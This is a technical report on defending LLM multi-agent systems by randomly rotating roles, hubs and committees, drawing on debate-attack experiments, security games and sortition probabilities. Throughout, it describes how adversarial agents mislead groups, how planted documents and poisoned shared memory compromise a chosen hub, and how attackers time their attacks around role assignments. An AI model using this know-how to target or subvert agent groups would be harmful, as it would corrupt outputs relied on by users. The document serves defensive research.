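# Randomized and rotating assignment of agent roles and neighbors as a defense

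## Agent positions, attackers and random assignment

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, and it may also use tools or vote. Developers build these systems to write software, check facts, plan trips and answer questions that a single model too often gets wrong. In many of them, some agents have more influence over the result than others. For example, one agent may assign the work, or read everyone's arguments and pick the answer. An attacker who controls that agent has far more influence than one who controls any other.

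Random and rotating assignment defends against this concentration by changing who leads, who judges or who exchanges messages with whom, so that an attacker cannot count on holding a central position or knowing which agent to attack. Blockchains and anonymity networks have used versions of this defense for years. Few studies have tested it directly on groups of language models, and the argument for using it there starts from measurements of how much an agent's position matters.

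### Roles and topologies

A role is a job in the group that different agents can hold. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed one large family of systems, in which agents argue over several rounds before settling on an answer. They coded 151 designs from 141 studies collected up to July 2025. Ordinary participants are debaters. Of the designs, 38.4% have a judge that makes the final decision, 21.9% have a summarizer that condenses the discussion, and 17.2% have a leader that decides who speaks and when. Motger and colleagues define the judge as a single agent, although at least one design they classify as having a judge uses a panel. One agent can also hold several of these roles at once, which concentrates influence further.

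The topology is the graph that shows which agents can send messages to which others. For example, six agents, numbered 1 to 6, might have to choose the right software tool for a customer's request from a list of five. In a star, agent 1 is the hub and exchanges messages with each of the other five, called leaves, which can reach one another only through it. In a chain, agent 1 passes its message to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and so on up to agent 6, which gives the answer. A ring is a chain in which agent 6 also sends to agent 1. In a complete graph, every agent can send messages to every other, which takes fifteen links, compared with five in the star.

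Most debate designs (72.2%) use the complete graph, and 23.2% use a more restricted network such as a star, a chain or a ring. Even when all debaters exchange messages, a single judge may make the decision, which gives attackers a central target they can control without controlling the debaters. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as having one designated decision agent that produces the output of the whole group.

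The links between agents stay fixed for the whole debate in 88.7% of the designs that Motger and colleagues coded, and change in 9.9%. Designs that change them usually do so for efficiency, by dropping agents that contribute little or strengthening the links to the most helpful peers. A few designs use rotation or chance. One swaps prosecution and defense between rounds in debates about fake news, another splits its agents at random into two teams, and some randomize the speaking order so that early speakers do not anchor the rest. Motger and colleagues treat all of these as choices in debate design and do not discuss them as protection against an attacker.

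### What a central position is worth

The clearest measurement on language-model agents comes from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put one attacker into a group of six agents and had the group discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. A hundred questions tested common sense, and another hundred asked for the best tool for a request, much like the example above. The attacker's instructions were to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut everyone else. Each agent first answered alone, then saw its neighbors' messages and could revise its answer. The researchers tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, and varied how stubborn and persuasive the honest agents were.

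The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It covers only the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the end when no attacker was present. The average rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete graph, and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf of a star. This ranking held across the model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others.

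To explain the gap, Abedini and colleagues borrow a model of opinion change from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In it, each agent's next belief is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbors' beliefs. The model fitted the recorded discussions well, accounting for between 85% and 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the question set. Now suppose the attacker never changes its mind. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $\psi$ the weight that an honest agent in the end gives to its neighbors as against its own initial belief, and $w$ the part of that weight which goes to the attacker when the attacker has to compete for it. The attacker's share of the group's final average opinion is then

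$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

$$r_{\text{complete}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w(N-1)\psi}{N\,(1-\psi(1-w))}$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\psi\,(1+(N-2)\psi)}{N\,(1-\psi^2(1-w))}$$

For six agents with $\psi = 0.5$ and attention split evenly over five neighbors ($w = 0.2$), the shares are 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23. These are very close to the measured success rates, but they are a different quantity and $\psi$ was chosen arbitrarily, so the resemblance should not count for much. The form of the formulas is more useful. The hub's share does not contain $w$ because a leaf's only neighbor is the hub, so an attacker at the hub has no competition for the leaf's attention.

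Everywhere else the attacker competes with honest agents, and adding more of them reduces its share. When attention is split evenly and the number of agents grows, the attacker's share approaches zero in the complete graph and at a leaf, but at the hub it falls only to $\psi$. Experiments with four to eight agents gave similar results. Larger groups generally resisted better, but an attacker at the hub still had an advantage.

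The attacker in this study did not know the topology, and the researchers chose its position. The figures therefore measure how much a position helps an attacker who already holds it, and every agent kept its position for all ten rounds. If the hub were drawn at random, an attacker limited to one of the six agents would hold it one time in six, so its average success should lie between the two figures for the star.

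Position seems to matter in chains too, though the evidence is rougher. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an adversary that leaves the agents unchanged but intercepts every message addressed to one victim and uses these messages to write instructions that steer it. On one set of biology questions, the attack succeeded in 93.1% of cases when the victim was the middle agent in a chain of three, and in 43.9% when the three agents formed a complete graph. On one set of programming tasks, the rates were nearly equal, at 95.2% in the chain and 96.3% in the complete graph. The comparison mixes the effects of the links and the decision rule, because the last agent submitted the answer in the chain, whereas a judge decided in the complete graph.

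He and colleagues also tried a "random" topology, which redraws the links between agents before each task. The attack still succeeded between 40.8% and 96.3% of the time, depending on the task, the attacker's goal and the software framework. This group had four agents instead of three, so the results don't show whether redrawing the links helped. The victim was also the same agent throughout, so the attacker could keep targeting it wherever the new links put it.

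These results are not directly comparable with those of Abedini and colleagues, because one study counts misled agents and the other counts corrupted outputs of the whole group. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, found that this problem is general and that researchers use "attack success rate" for quite different events.

### What attackers can do and when they choose

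A static attacker controls a fixed set of agents, chosen before the group assigns roles. If it controls agent 4, it gets whatever role agent 4 is assigned. An adaptive attacker waits until it learns who holds which role and then picks its target. If agent 2 becomes the hub, the attacker targets agent 2, for instance by planting instructions in a document that agent 2 will read. Rotating the hub role keeps it away from a static attacker most of the time. Rotation hinders an adaptive attacker only if the role moves on before the attacker can learn the assignment and act on it.

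Abedini and colleagues use the word "adaptive" in a different sense. Their adaptive attacker answers calibration questions correctly, earns a high trust score and then misleads the group. It never chooses a target after seeing the roles, so results against it do not show how a rotating hub would fare.

An attacker who wants to target the hub has to find it first. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* considers an outsider who tries to reconstruct the links between agents from what they can observe of the system. *Illusion* (2026) leaves the hub in place and hides it by adding fake links and messages, which made the topology much harder to infer while largely preserving the group's output. The tests covered three topologies, and extending the method to groups whose links change remains future work. Whether hiding and reshuffling would reinforce each other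 is an open question.

A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, which includes lying and colluding with others. The term comes from distributed computing, where the classical guarantees of agreement require that fewer than one third of the members be Byzantine, so a group needs at least seven members to tolerate two Byzantine ones. This bound transfers badly to language models because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains, the classical theory assumes that members' behavior is deterministic and verifiable and that the number of bad members is fixed and known. Language models give varying answers to the same input, and a malicious prompt can spread from agent to agent, so the number of bad members may grow during a run.

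In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs many identities, which defeats any lottery that gives each identity one ticket. If a pool contains five honest agents and fifteen identities controlled by one attacker, the attacker wins three draws out of four on average, even if the draw is fair. Yang and colleagues note that a claim about the fraction of malicious members in an open system is incomplete until the system's rules define who counts as a member. Some blockchain designs instead weight each member's chance of selection. In *Proof of Commitment* (2026), that chance is proportional to a commitment score, so an extra identity with no score doesn't improve the attacker's odds.

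All of this assumes that the attacker is a member of the group or an outsider. Yang and colleagues also describe attackers who control shared infrastructure, such as the coordinator or the router. An attacker who controls the program that assigns roles can make any agent the hub, so reassignment offers no protection.

### Known schedules, announced draws and secret draws

"Rotation" and "random assignment" are loose terms for three procedures that differ in notice, the time between when an assignment becomes known and when it takes effect.

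Under a known schedule, agent 1 is the hub in round 1, agent 2 is the hub in round 2, and so on, until the turn returns to agent 1 after agent 6. The schedule spreads the role evenly and stops any one agent from holding it for long, but an adaptive attacker can work out any future hub in advance, such as agent 4 in round 40.

When a group assigns roles at random and announces them before a round starts, an attacker can't know which agent will be the hub until the announcement. If the group draws tonight for tomorrow's task, the attacker then has the night to compromise the new hub. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast the attacker can work.

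In a secret draw, each agent learns privately whether it has been chosen, and the others find out when it acts, so an attacker has to guess who was chosen. Blockchains do this with cryptography. Each validator (a member that proposes blocks or votes on them) can compute its own draw with a private key and a verifiable random function, as in *Proof of Commitment*. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) explains that only the key holder can compute the function's output, and anyone with the public key can check it.

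A static attacker who controls agent 4 does about equally well under all three procedures, because agent 4 is the hub in roughly one round out of six under each. A researcher who tests only against static attackers may therefore see no difference between a published timetable and a secret lottery. The choice of procedure matters once the attacker can pick its target late.

Secrecy also suits roles that finish their job in one message, such as proposing an answer or casting a vote. The hub of a star cannot stay secret, because the five leaves have to know where to send their messages, and a leader reveals itself with its first instruction. These roles need short terms instead, so that the agent gives up the role before an attacker can make use of knowing who holds it. This conclusion is based on how the roles work, not on experiments.

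### Random assignment among published defenses

Yang and colleagues sort the published defenses for groups of language-model agents into four families, and random assignment of roles or neighbors is not one of them. Some defenses control identity, permissions and the authority to act. Others adjust how much agents trust one another or how the group combines their contributions. Many detect suspicious agents or messages and contain the damage. The rest restrict what information and stored state can pass between agents. The defenses most similar to random assignment are those based on trust and structure, in which designers change the topology before a run or reduce an agent's influence after it behaves badly. These changes are based on a judgment about which links or agents are risky, not on chance.

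*SAIGuard* (2026) takes the more common approach. It predicts how a message would change the group's state and intercepts harmful messages before delivery. This kind of defense leaves the hub in place and tries to keep harmful messages from reaching it. The tests used groups of eight agents in chain, tree, star and random topologies.

Few experiments create the conditions needed to measure the effect of rotation. Yang and colleagues note that many studies fix membership, topology and roles, and they call role reassignment during a run "less studied". Of the 44 evaluation works they audited, 42 keep membership fixed and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents. An experiment with fixed membership can still rotate roles, but it cannot test a lottery in an open group, where Sybil attacks are the main worry.

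There is at least one published exception, *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It divides a group of agents into workers, which do the task, and auditors, which check the workers' messages. For each message under audit, the system draws a few lightweight auditors at random. If they all approve the message, it goes through. If any of them objects, a panel of stronger auditors decides by majority vote. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot predict the draw and controls fewer than a third of the auditors. In their experiments, attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on average, and the defense recovered 19.8 of those points.

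It is unclear how much of that recovery comes from the random draw. The body of the paper compares different models for the lightweight auditors, different choices of agents to audit and different numbers of audit stages, but it does not compare randomly drawn auditors with fixed ones. The experiment was also too small to show much of a difference. With six auditors, the assumed limit allows at most one compromised auditor, so any three auditors, drawn or fixed, include at least two honest ones, and one objection is enough to trigger the panel.

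In the same paper, Wang and colleagues compared auditing the most central agents with auditing agents picked at random. In a star network under attack, accuracy on common-sense questions was 90.78% with targeted audits and 85.67% with random ones. In a complete graph, where no agent is more central than another, the two figures were almost equal (90.13% and 90.07%). Choosing the auditors at random may make them harder to corrupt, but choosing at random which agents to audit leaves a known hub unaudited part of the time.

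Timing can also be randomized. Abedini and colleagues tested trust scores that the system owner updates on a random fifth of the questions, so that the attacker cannot tell when good behavior will count. With Qwen3-235B, the success of the attacker that games the calibration questions fell from 0.61 with frozen scores to 0.08 with random updates. However, the experiment only compared random updates with no updates, and did not test updates on a schedule the attacker knows.

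## When unpredictable assignment limits an attacker

The protection a secret draw can give a group is easiest to work out in a game with a single round. The group has $n$ equally capable agents, one of which will hold a decisive role, such as judge. The attacker can compromise $k$ agents of its choice before the round starts and wins if a compromised agent gets the role.

If the group chooses the judge predictably, the attacker wins every time, even if it can compromise only one agent ($k = 1$), because it can compromise the one that will serve. A published rotation is therefore as vulnerable to this attack as a permanent judge. If the group draws the judge uniformly at random, and the attacker has to pick its agents before it learns the result, the attacker wins with probability $k/n$. In a group of six, that probability is 1/6 with one compromised agent and 1/3 with two.

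### Why no other rule does better

Suppose the group draws agent $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the attacker knows these odds but not the outcome. It will compromise the $k$ agents with the highest odds. All $n$ probabilities add up to 1, so they average $1/n$, and the $k$ largest must average at least as much. If $S$ is the set of agents that the attacker compromises, then

$$\max_{|S|=k}\ \sum_{i\in S} p_i\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n}$$

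When $k < n$, the two sides are equal only if every agent is equally likely to be drawn. For instance, a group that draws agent 1 half the time loses half the time to an attacker who targets agent 1.

An attacker that picks its $k$ agents at random includes the eventual judge with probability $k/n$, whatever rule the group uses. The uniform draw limits every attacker to that same probability, so the group can publish its odds without losing anything, provided the outcome stays secret.

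Police and air marshals already use this kind of reasoning. In a security game, a defender has a few guards for many targets and commits to a random schedule. The attacker watches long enough to learn the odds and then chooses a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs that make such schedules. ARMOR assigned road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigned US air marshals to flights. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) counts these deployments among the most successful applications of game theory. A patrol tries to be where the attacker strikes, while a group of agents wants its judge to be somewhere else, but both defenses rely on the attacker knowing only the odds.

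In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the same odds are best whether or not the attacker studies them. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many games where the two sides' interests are not exact opposites, odds chosen for an attacker who studies them also work against one who doesn't, as long as the attacker can hit only one target. When the attacker could hit several targets at once, this was not true in a relatively large share of the games they tested.

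### Agents that differ in security or skill

The uniform draw is best only when all agents are equally easy to compromise. Suppose an attempt to compromise agent $j$ succeeds with probability $a_j$, and the attacker can make one attempt on each of $k$ agents. An attempt on agent $j$ helps the attacker with probability $p_j a_j$, because the attempt has to succeed and the draw has to select that agent. With a single attempt, the attacker targets the agent with the largest product, so the group does best by making all the products equal, drawing each agent with probability proportional to $1/a_j$.

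Biologists know this game as one between predator and prey. The prey hides in one of $n$ places, the predator searches $k$ of them, and its chance of a catch differs from place to place. Gal and Casas solved it in 2014, as *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) recounts. If both sides play as well as they can, the attacker's chance of success is

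$$V = \min\left(\frac{k}{\sum_j 1/a_j},\ \min_j a_j\right)$$

When every attempt is certain to work, this reduces to $k/n$. The second term is the chance of compromising the most secure agent, and it matters once the attacker can make many attempts.

For example, in a group of six agents, an attempt might work 80% of the time on each of five agents and 20% of the time on the sixth, which is hardened. A weighted draw picks the hardened agent 44% of the time and each of the others 11% of the time. The attacker's chances of success are then as follows.

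| Attempts | Uniform draw | Weighted draw | Always the hardened agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If the attacker gets three attempts, the group should stop assigning the role at random and leave it with its most secure agent. Random assignment compensates for agents that an attacker can compromise, so a group with one very secure agent needs it less.

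The weights also depend on estimates that may be wrong. If the hardened agent is as easy to compromise as the rest, an attacker who knows this can aim its one attempt at that agent, which gets 44% of the draws, and succeed 36% of the time, compared with 13% under a uniform draw. A group with poor estimates may therefore prefer a uniform draw.

Attempts can also differ in effort. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) studies a game in which a searcher keeps looking until it finds the hider. Each look at place $i$ takes time $t_i$ and, if the hider is there, succeeds with probability $\alpha_i$. Hiding in each place with probability proportional to $t_i/\alpha_i$ is a reasonable choice, since it favors places that are slow to search and easy to miss. Similarly, a group of agents can give the role more often to agents that take longer to attack and resist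 more attempts. If the attacker instead has a fixed amount of total effort and some agents take more effort to attack than others, finding its best set of targets is the knapsack problem, for which good approximations are quick to compute.

When agents differ in skill, drawing from a smaller pool of better agents can reduce errors even though the draw is easier to predict. Suppose three of the six agents err on 5% of tasks when they judge honestly, and the other three err on 35%. Before half of the tasks, an attacker compromises one of the better agents, which then always gives the wrong answer. A uniform draw among all six gives errors on 28% of tasks. A draw among the three better agents gives 21%, even though the attacker now guesses right one time in three instead of one in six. Always using the same good agent gives 53%. If the attacker strikes on every task, the smaller pool loses its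 advantage, with errors on 37% of tasks against 36% for the full group. The best pool size therefore depends on how often attacks happen, which the group rarely knows.

The best probabilities also depend on what the group most wants to avoid. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets. The attacker finds the targets equally appealing, but the defender values a capture more at some than at others. Guarding each target with probability one third limits the attacker's gain the most, but the defender gets its best guaranteed result with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

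### Time to compromise, notice and term

The one-round game assumes that the attacker commits itself before the draw. Against an adaptive attacker, the outcome depends on how quickly it can act. Let $c$ be the time it needs to compromise a chosen agent, $D$ the notice and $L$ the term. If the attacker starts as soon as the assignment becomes known, the role takes effect after $D$, the term ends after $D + L$, and the attack arrives before the end only if

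$$c < D + L$$

An attack that meets this condition gives the attacker the role for the whole term if $c$ is at most $D$. If $c$ is longer, the attacker misses the start of the term and holds the role only for the remaining $D + L - c$.

Suppose an attacker needs 40 minutes to place a malicious document where a chosen agent will read it. A group of six agents randomly picks a new hub for each 15-minute task and announces the choice one minute before the task starts. The attacker has only 16 minutes between the announcement and the end of the task, so the document arrives 24 minutes after the agent has stopped being the hub. The attacker's best remaining option is to compromise one agent in advance, which gives a one-in-six chance that the group picks that agent as hub for a given task.

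Suppose the same group makes the same random draw but publishes it 12 hours ahead, perhaps so that other systems can prepare. The attacker is ready more than 11 hours before the task starts and controls the hub throughout, so the draw gives no protection even though it is as random as before. A shorter term would not help either, because the attacker would still have 12 hours' notice, which is longer than the attack takes.

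Between these extremes, a one-hour term with one minute of notice would leave the attacker in control for the last 21 minutes. Whether that matters depends on when the hub does its important work. It would expose a judge that announces its decision at the end, but not a leader that assigns all the work in the first ten minutes.

These times are invented, but blockchain designers use the same comparison. In the model used in *Hybrid Consensus* (Pass and Shi, 2017), an attacker names a target and gains control of it only after a delay. The attacker is fully adaptive if the delay is zero and static if it is infinite. The design replaces its committee at regular intervals, and before each change it waits until all members agree on who was chosen, which gives the attacker notice. Pass and Shi prove the design secure if corruption takes longer than a certain multiple of the time scale that governs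 both this wait and the committee's term.

How easily that condition is met depends on the system. *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast* (2023) assumes that an attacker's corruptions take effect after a delay, which can be hours or days. In *Albatross* (2019), a blockchain protocol with very short turns, the attacker learns which validator is next only about as long in advance as a block takes to spread through the network, so it would have to compromise validators within seconds. The two papers describe different systems, but an attacker with the delay assumed in the first would be too slow to compromise Albatross validators in time.

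If a term can vary in length, the condition gives a probability. *Using Throughput-Centric Byzantine Broadcast to Tolerate Malicious Majority in Blockchains* (2021) considers an attacker who sees which committee the network has drawn and tries to corrupt it before it finishes its work. The bound on the attacker's chance of success falls by a factor of about seven for each extra period the corruption takes.

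It is risky to assume that language-model agents take as long to corrupt as blockchain validators. Taking over a validator usually means breaking into a computer or stealing a key, but an agent can be compromised by text. An attacker with a prepared message and a channel to the new hub might need only seconds. If the corruption time $c$ is close to zero, rotation can't outpace the attacker unless the role ends before the attacker learns who holds it.

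The attacker's preparation and anything it has to learn also count toward $c$. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, study power grids whose operators alter the electrical properties of transmission lines, so that false readings based on the old settings no longer look consistent. They cite earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be practical, given how long an attacker needs to learn the new settings. They also note that most existing methods compute one set of changes for each operating condition. Similar conditions therefore produce similar settings, which an attacker who has seen them before can exploit. A group of agents would have the same problem if a program always picked the same leader for the same kind of task, because the attacker could predict each change of leader even if changes were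 frequent.

An outsider can get notice without an announcement by inferring which agent is the hub, as the attacker in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* tries to do. If the attacker identifies the hub only after the term has started, $D$ is negative and the condition still applies. For example, if the term lasts 15 minutes and the attacker identifies the hub after five, the attack has to take less than ten minutes.

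A published timetable can work well for inspections, where the defender wants to reach the attacker's target before the attack is complete. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023) models a patrol that moves between places, each of which takes a known number of rounds to attack. If every attack lasts at least as long as a full tour, a fixed tour catches every attacker. If attacks are faster, the patrol should visit places at random, with more visits to those that take less time to attack.

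For example, suppose an inspector can check one of three agents each round, and an attack takes one round on agent 1 but two rounds on either of the others. By the method of John and colleagues, an inspector that picks its target independently each round should check agent 1 about 46% of the time and each of the others about 27%. It then has about a 46% chance of catching an attack on any of the three. If it checked all three equally often, the attacker would choose agent 1 and be caught only a third of the time.

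Comparing $c$ with $D + L$ assumes that an agent's power ends with its term, which is not true in the system Pass and Shi describe. An attacker can corrupt an entire former committee and use its keys to sign a false version of past decisions, and a newcomer to the network cannot tell which version is real. The remedy is for each committee to record a fingerprint of its decisions on the blockchain before it leaves office. A former leader among language-model agents might similarly keep a password, or other agents might keep following its old instructions. Rotation would then have to include revoking that access. An agent compromised too late to be useful in one term may also be drawn again, so exposure can add up over many draws.

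### The six-agent star

The game can now be applied to the star from the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, in which one attacker misled 0.65 of the honest agents on average from the hub and 0.24 from a leaf. Suppose the group draws its hub uniformly for each task and the attacker controls one agent that it chose beforehand. That agent is the hub one time in six and a leaf otherwise, so the expected attack success rate is

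$$\frac{1}{6}(0.65) + \frac{5}{6}(0.24) \approx 0.31$$

This rate was calculated from measured figures rather than measured in a group that draws its hub at random. It is less than half the rate for an attacker who could choose the hub, but higher than the 0.24 for one stuck at a leaf. A group that is certain its hub is honest would therefore make things worse by rotating the role. Rotation helps because the group does not have to know which agent is honest.

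The result is also close to the 0.33 that Abedini and colleagues measured in a complete graph. If the calculation holds, a star with a randomly chosen hub would resist one static attacker about as well as a complete graph, with a third of the links.

The experimental design partly supports the averaging. The researchers placed the attacker at random on one of the five leaves, so 0.24 is already an average over leaves, and all the agents used models of equal ability. But both rates are also averages over six language models and several personality settings, so the result for a particular group could be quite different. The figures also cannot be used for two attackers, who might reinforce each other.

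If an adaptive attacker can compromise the hub before the task begins, the rate goes back to 0.65. More generally, if the attacker holds the hub with probability $q$ and a leaf otherwise, the expected rate is $0.24 + 0.41q$. The comparison of times applies to the star through $q$, because short notice keeps $q$ near one sixth and long notice moves it toward 1.

Larger groups should benefit more from random assignment. Abedini and colleagues fitted an opinion model to their discussions. If honest agents in that model give half of their weight to neighbors, divided evenly, an attacker in a randomly assigned position has an average share of 0.29 in the final opinion of a group of six. With 24 agents, that share falls to 0.08. An attacker who can always take the hub keeps a share of 0.52.

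None of this covers a group that changes its hub during a task, because the agents in the experiment never changed places and beliefs carry over from one round to the next. An attacker who is the hub in round 3 could mislead agents that keep repeating the error among themselves after the attacker has moved to a leaf. But an honest hub in a later round might correct them. If the group drew a new hub each round, the attacker would have a 0.84 probability of being the hub at least once in ten rounds, but usually for only one or two rounds. Averaging the two measured rates cannot show which effect would be stronger.

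### Flaws that all agents share

In the $k/n$ result, $k$ is the number of compromised agents, but the attacker may not need separate effort to compromise each one. When all $n$ agents run the same model, a message that misleads one may mislead them all. In that case $k = n$, and the attacker wins with certainty because any agent drawn for the role is compromised.

A simple formula shows the limit. Let $s$ be the probability that the attacker has found a flaw shared by the whole group. If it has not, it falls back on $k$ agents chosen in advance, so its overall chance of success is

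$$s + (1-s)\frac{k}{n}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and one compromised agent, this is 0.58 in a group of six and just over 0.50 in a group of a hundred. Adding agents can't bring it below $s$.

Direct measurements of shared errors come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had agents trade on the answers to questions built around common misconceptions. Ten agents running the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made strongly correlated errors, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.70 between pairs. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

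$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and this number stayed about the same for groups of five to forty agents. Across four different models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving agents of the same model distinct roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, so instructions alone may provide some of the benefit of mixing models.

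Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. But they measured mistakes made without an attacker, and agents that make the same mistakes are not necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks. The choice of questions may also have inflated the correlations, since models can learn common misconceptions from the same training data.

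Larger commercial models seem to share errors as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate what the models have in common. Each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so one surprising event moves all three errors in the same direction, even if the models reasoned independently.

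A poisoned source can defeat random assignment even when the models have nothing in common. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how a corrupted tool result can pass through one agent's summary and reach the next agent as an instruction, and how poisoned messages spread through shared memory. If every candidate for the hub reads that memory before it starts work, the attacker does not need to know which one will be drawn.

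Mixing models makes the draw useful again if their weaknesses differ. Suppose a group of six agents runs three models, two agents on each, and an attack works on only one of the models. The attacker then controls two agents, and a uniform draw assigns a given role to one of them with probability one third. But models from different providers can share weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, and recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting providers. For a group that assigns roles by lot, the useful test would be to try the same attack on every agent in the pool and count how many it compromises, since that number is the $k$ in $k/n$.

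## Drawing a committee by lot

The draws described so far fill one role, so the attacker needs to compromise only the agent that gets it. A group can also draw several agents, called a committee, to decide by vote on its behalf, and the attacker must then compromise most of them. Selecting members by lot from an eligible pool is called sortition. The practice is much older than computers, and its early users were also trying to stop bribery.

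### Lotteries in Athens and Venice

In the fourth century BC, Athenian jurors arrived at the courts without knowing whether they would serve or on which case. One draw selected the day's jurors, and another assigned each of them to a court, which usually had 500 members. Every juror carried a staff in the color of his court, so that nobody could gather friendly jurors in one room. Magistrates also drew lots for their courts. The man who hung up the jurors' name tickets got the job by lot too, because a permanent ticket-hanger could have tampered with the results.

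Venice used a more elaborate procedure to elect its head of state, the doge, from 1268 to 1797. A lottery picked 30 of about 480 eligible oligarchs, and a second lottery cut those to nine. The nine elected a college of 40, a lottery reduced it to 12, and the process continued until a college of 41 elected the doge. Mowbray and Gollmann explain in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007) that the lots kept would-be bribers from predicting who would sit in the final college. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (2020) interprets the whole procedure as a way to stop one family or clique from installing its candidate and taking permanent control.

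Mowbray and Gollmann also derive a formula for how well the procedure resists corruption. Suppose an attacker has bought part of a large electorate and everyone else supports a single rival. By their formula, the attacker's candidate wins about 33% of the time if the attacker has bought 40% of the voters, and about 67% of the time if it has bought 60%. In a simple majority vote of the whole electorate, the candidate would always lose in the first case and always win in the second. The lottery therefore helps an attacker who controls a minority and hurts one who controls a majority, and the same is true of a committee of agents.

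The weakest point was probably the person drawing the lots. From 1328 this was a boy, the first one a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and released him at the right moment.

### The chance of a corrupted majority

Suppose a pool of $n$ agents contains $k$ corrupted ones, and the group draws a committee of $m$ at random. If $X$ is the number of corrupted members on the committee, the chance that there are at least $t$ of them is

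$$P(X \ge t) = \sum_{j=t}^{\min(k,m)} \frac{\binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{m-j}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

The denominator counts all possible committees, and each numerator counts those with exactly $j$ corrupted members. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. It applies when the attacker chooses its $k$ agents before learning the result of the draw.

If 20 agents in a pool of 100 are corrupted, a leader drawn at random is corrupted 20% of the time. A random committee of five has a corrupted majority about 5.3% of the time, since 4,005,504 of the 75,287,520 possible committees have three or more corrupted members. The table gives the chance of a corrupted majority for other committee sizes, and for a pool with 40 corrupted agents.

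| Committee size | 20 of 100 corrupted | 40 of 100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 31% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 11 | 0.75% | 23% |
| 21 | 0.015% | 15% |

A larger committee helps a lot when the attacker holds a fifth of the pool, and much less when it holds two fifths. If the attacker held more than half, a larger committee would make things worse.

An attacker who can corrupt 20 agents after learning who sits on a fixed committee can take over any committee of up to 39 members. Announcing a random draw too early gives the attacker the same opportunity.

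The risk also depends on how many votes a decision needs. A higher threshold makes it harder for corrupted members to force a decision but easier for them to block one. The chances for a committee of five drawn from the pool with 20 corrupted agents are as follows.

| Votes needed to approve | Attacker can approve alone | Attacker can block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
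| 4 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 68% |

A committee that approves payments might require four votes out of five, because a blocked payment usually does less harm than a fraudulent one. *The Power of Random Choice* (Granström and Olsson, 2026) studies anonymous committees for systems such as Certificate Transparency, and it too treats a committee's expected size and the number of endorsements it needs as the two key settings.

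Some committees need more than an honest majority. Classical agreement guarantees, for example, require fewer than a third of the members to be Byzantine. A committee of 21 drawn from the same pool violates that condition 8.3% of the time, although it has a corrupted majority only 0.015% of the time. This is one reason blockchain committees are much larger than any that a team of language models would use.

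### Small groups of agents

Most groups in experiments with language models have fewer than ten agents, and a lottery offers less protection in groups that small. Suppose two of seven agents are corrupted and the group draws a committee of three. Of the 35 possible committees, five contain both corrupted agents, so the attacker gets a majority one time in seven.

That risk accumulates if the group draws a new committee for each decision. Over 20 independent draws, the chance that the attacker gets at least one majority is

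$$1 - \left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^{20} \approx 0.95$$

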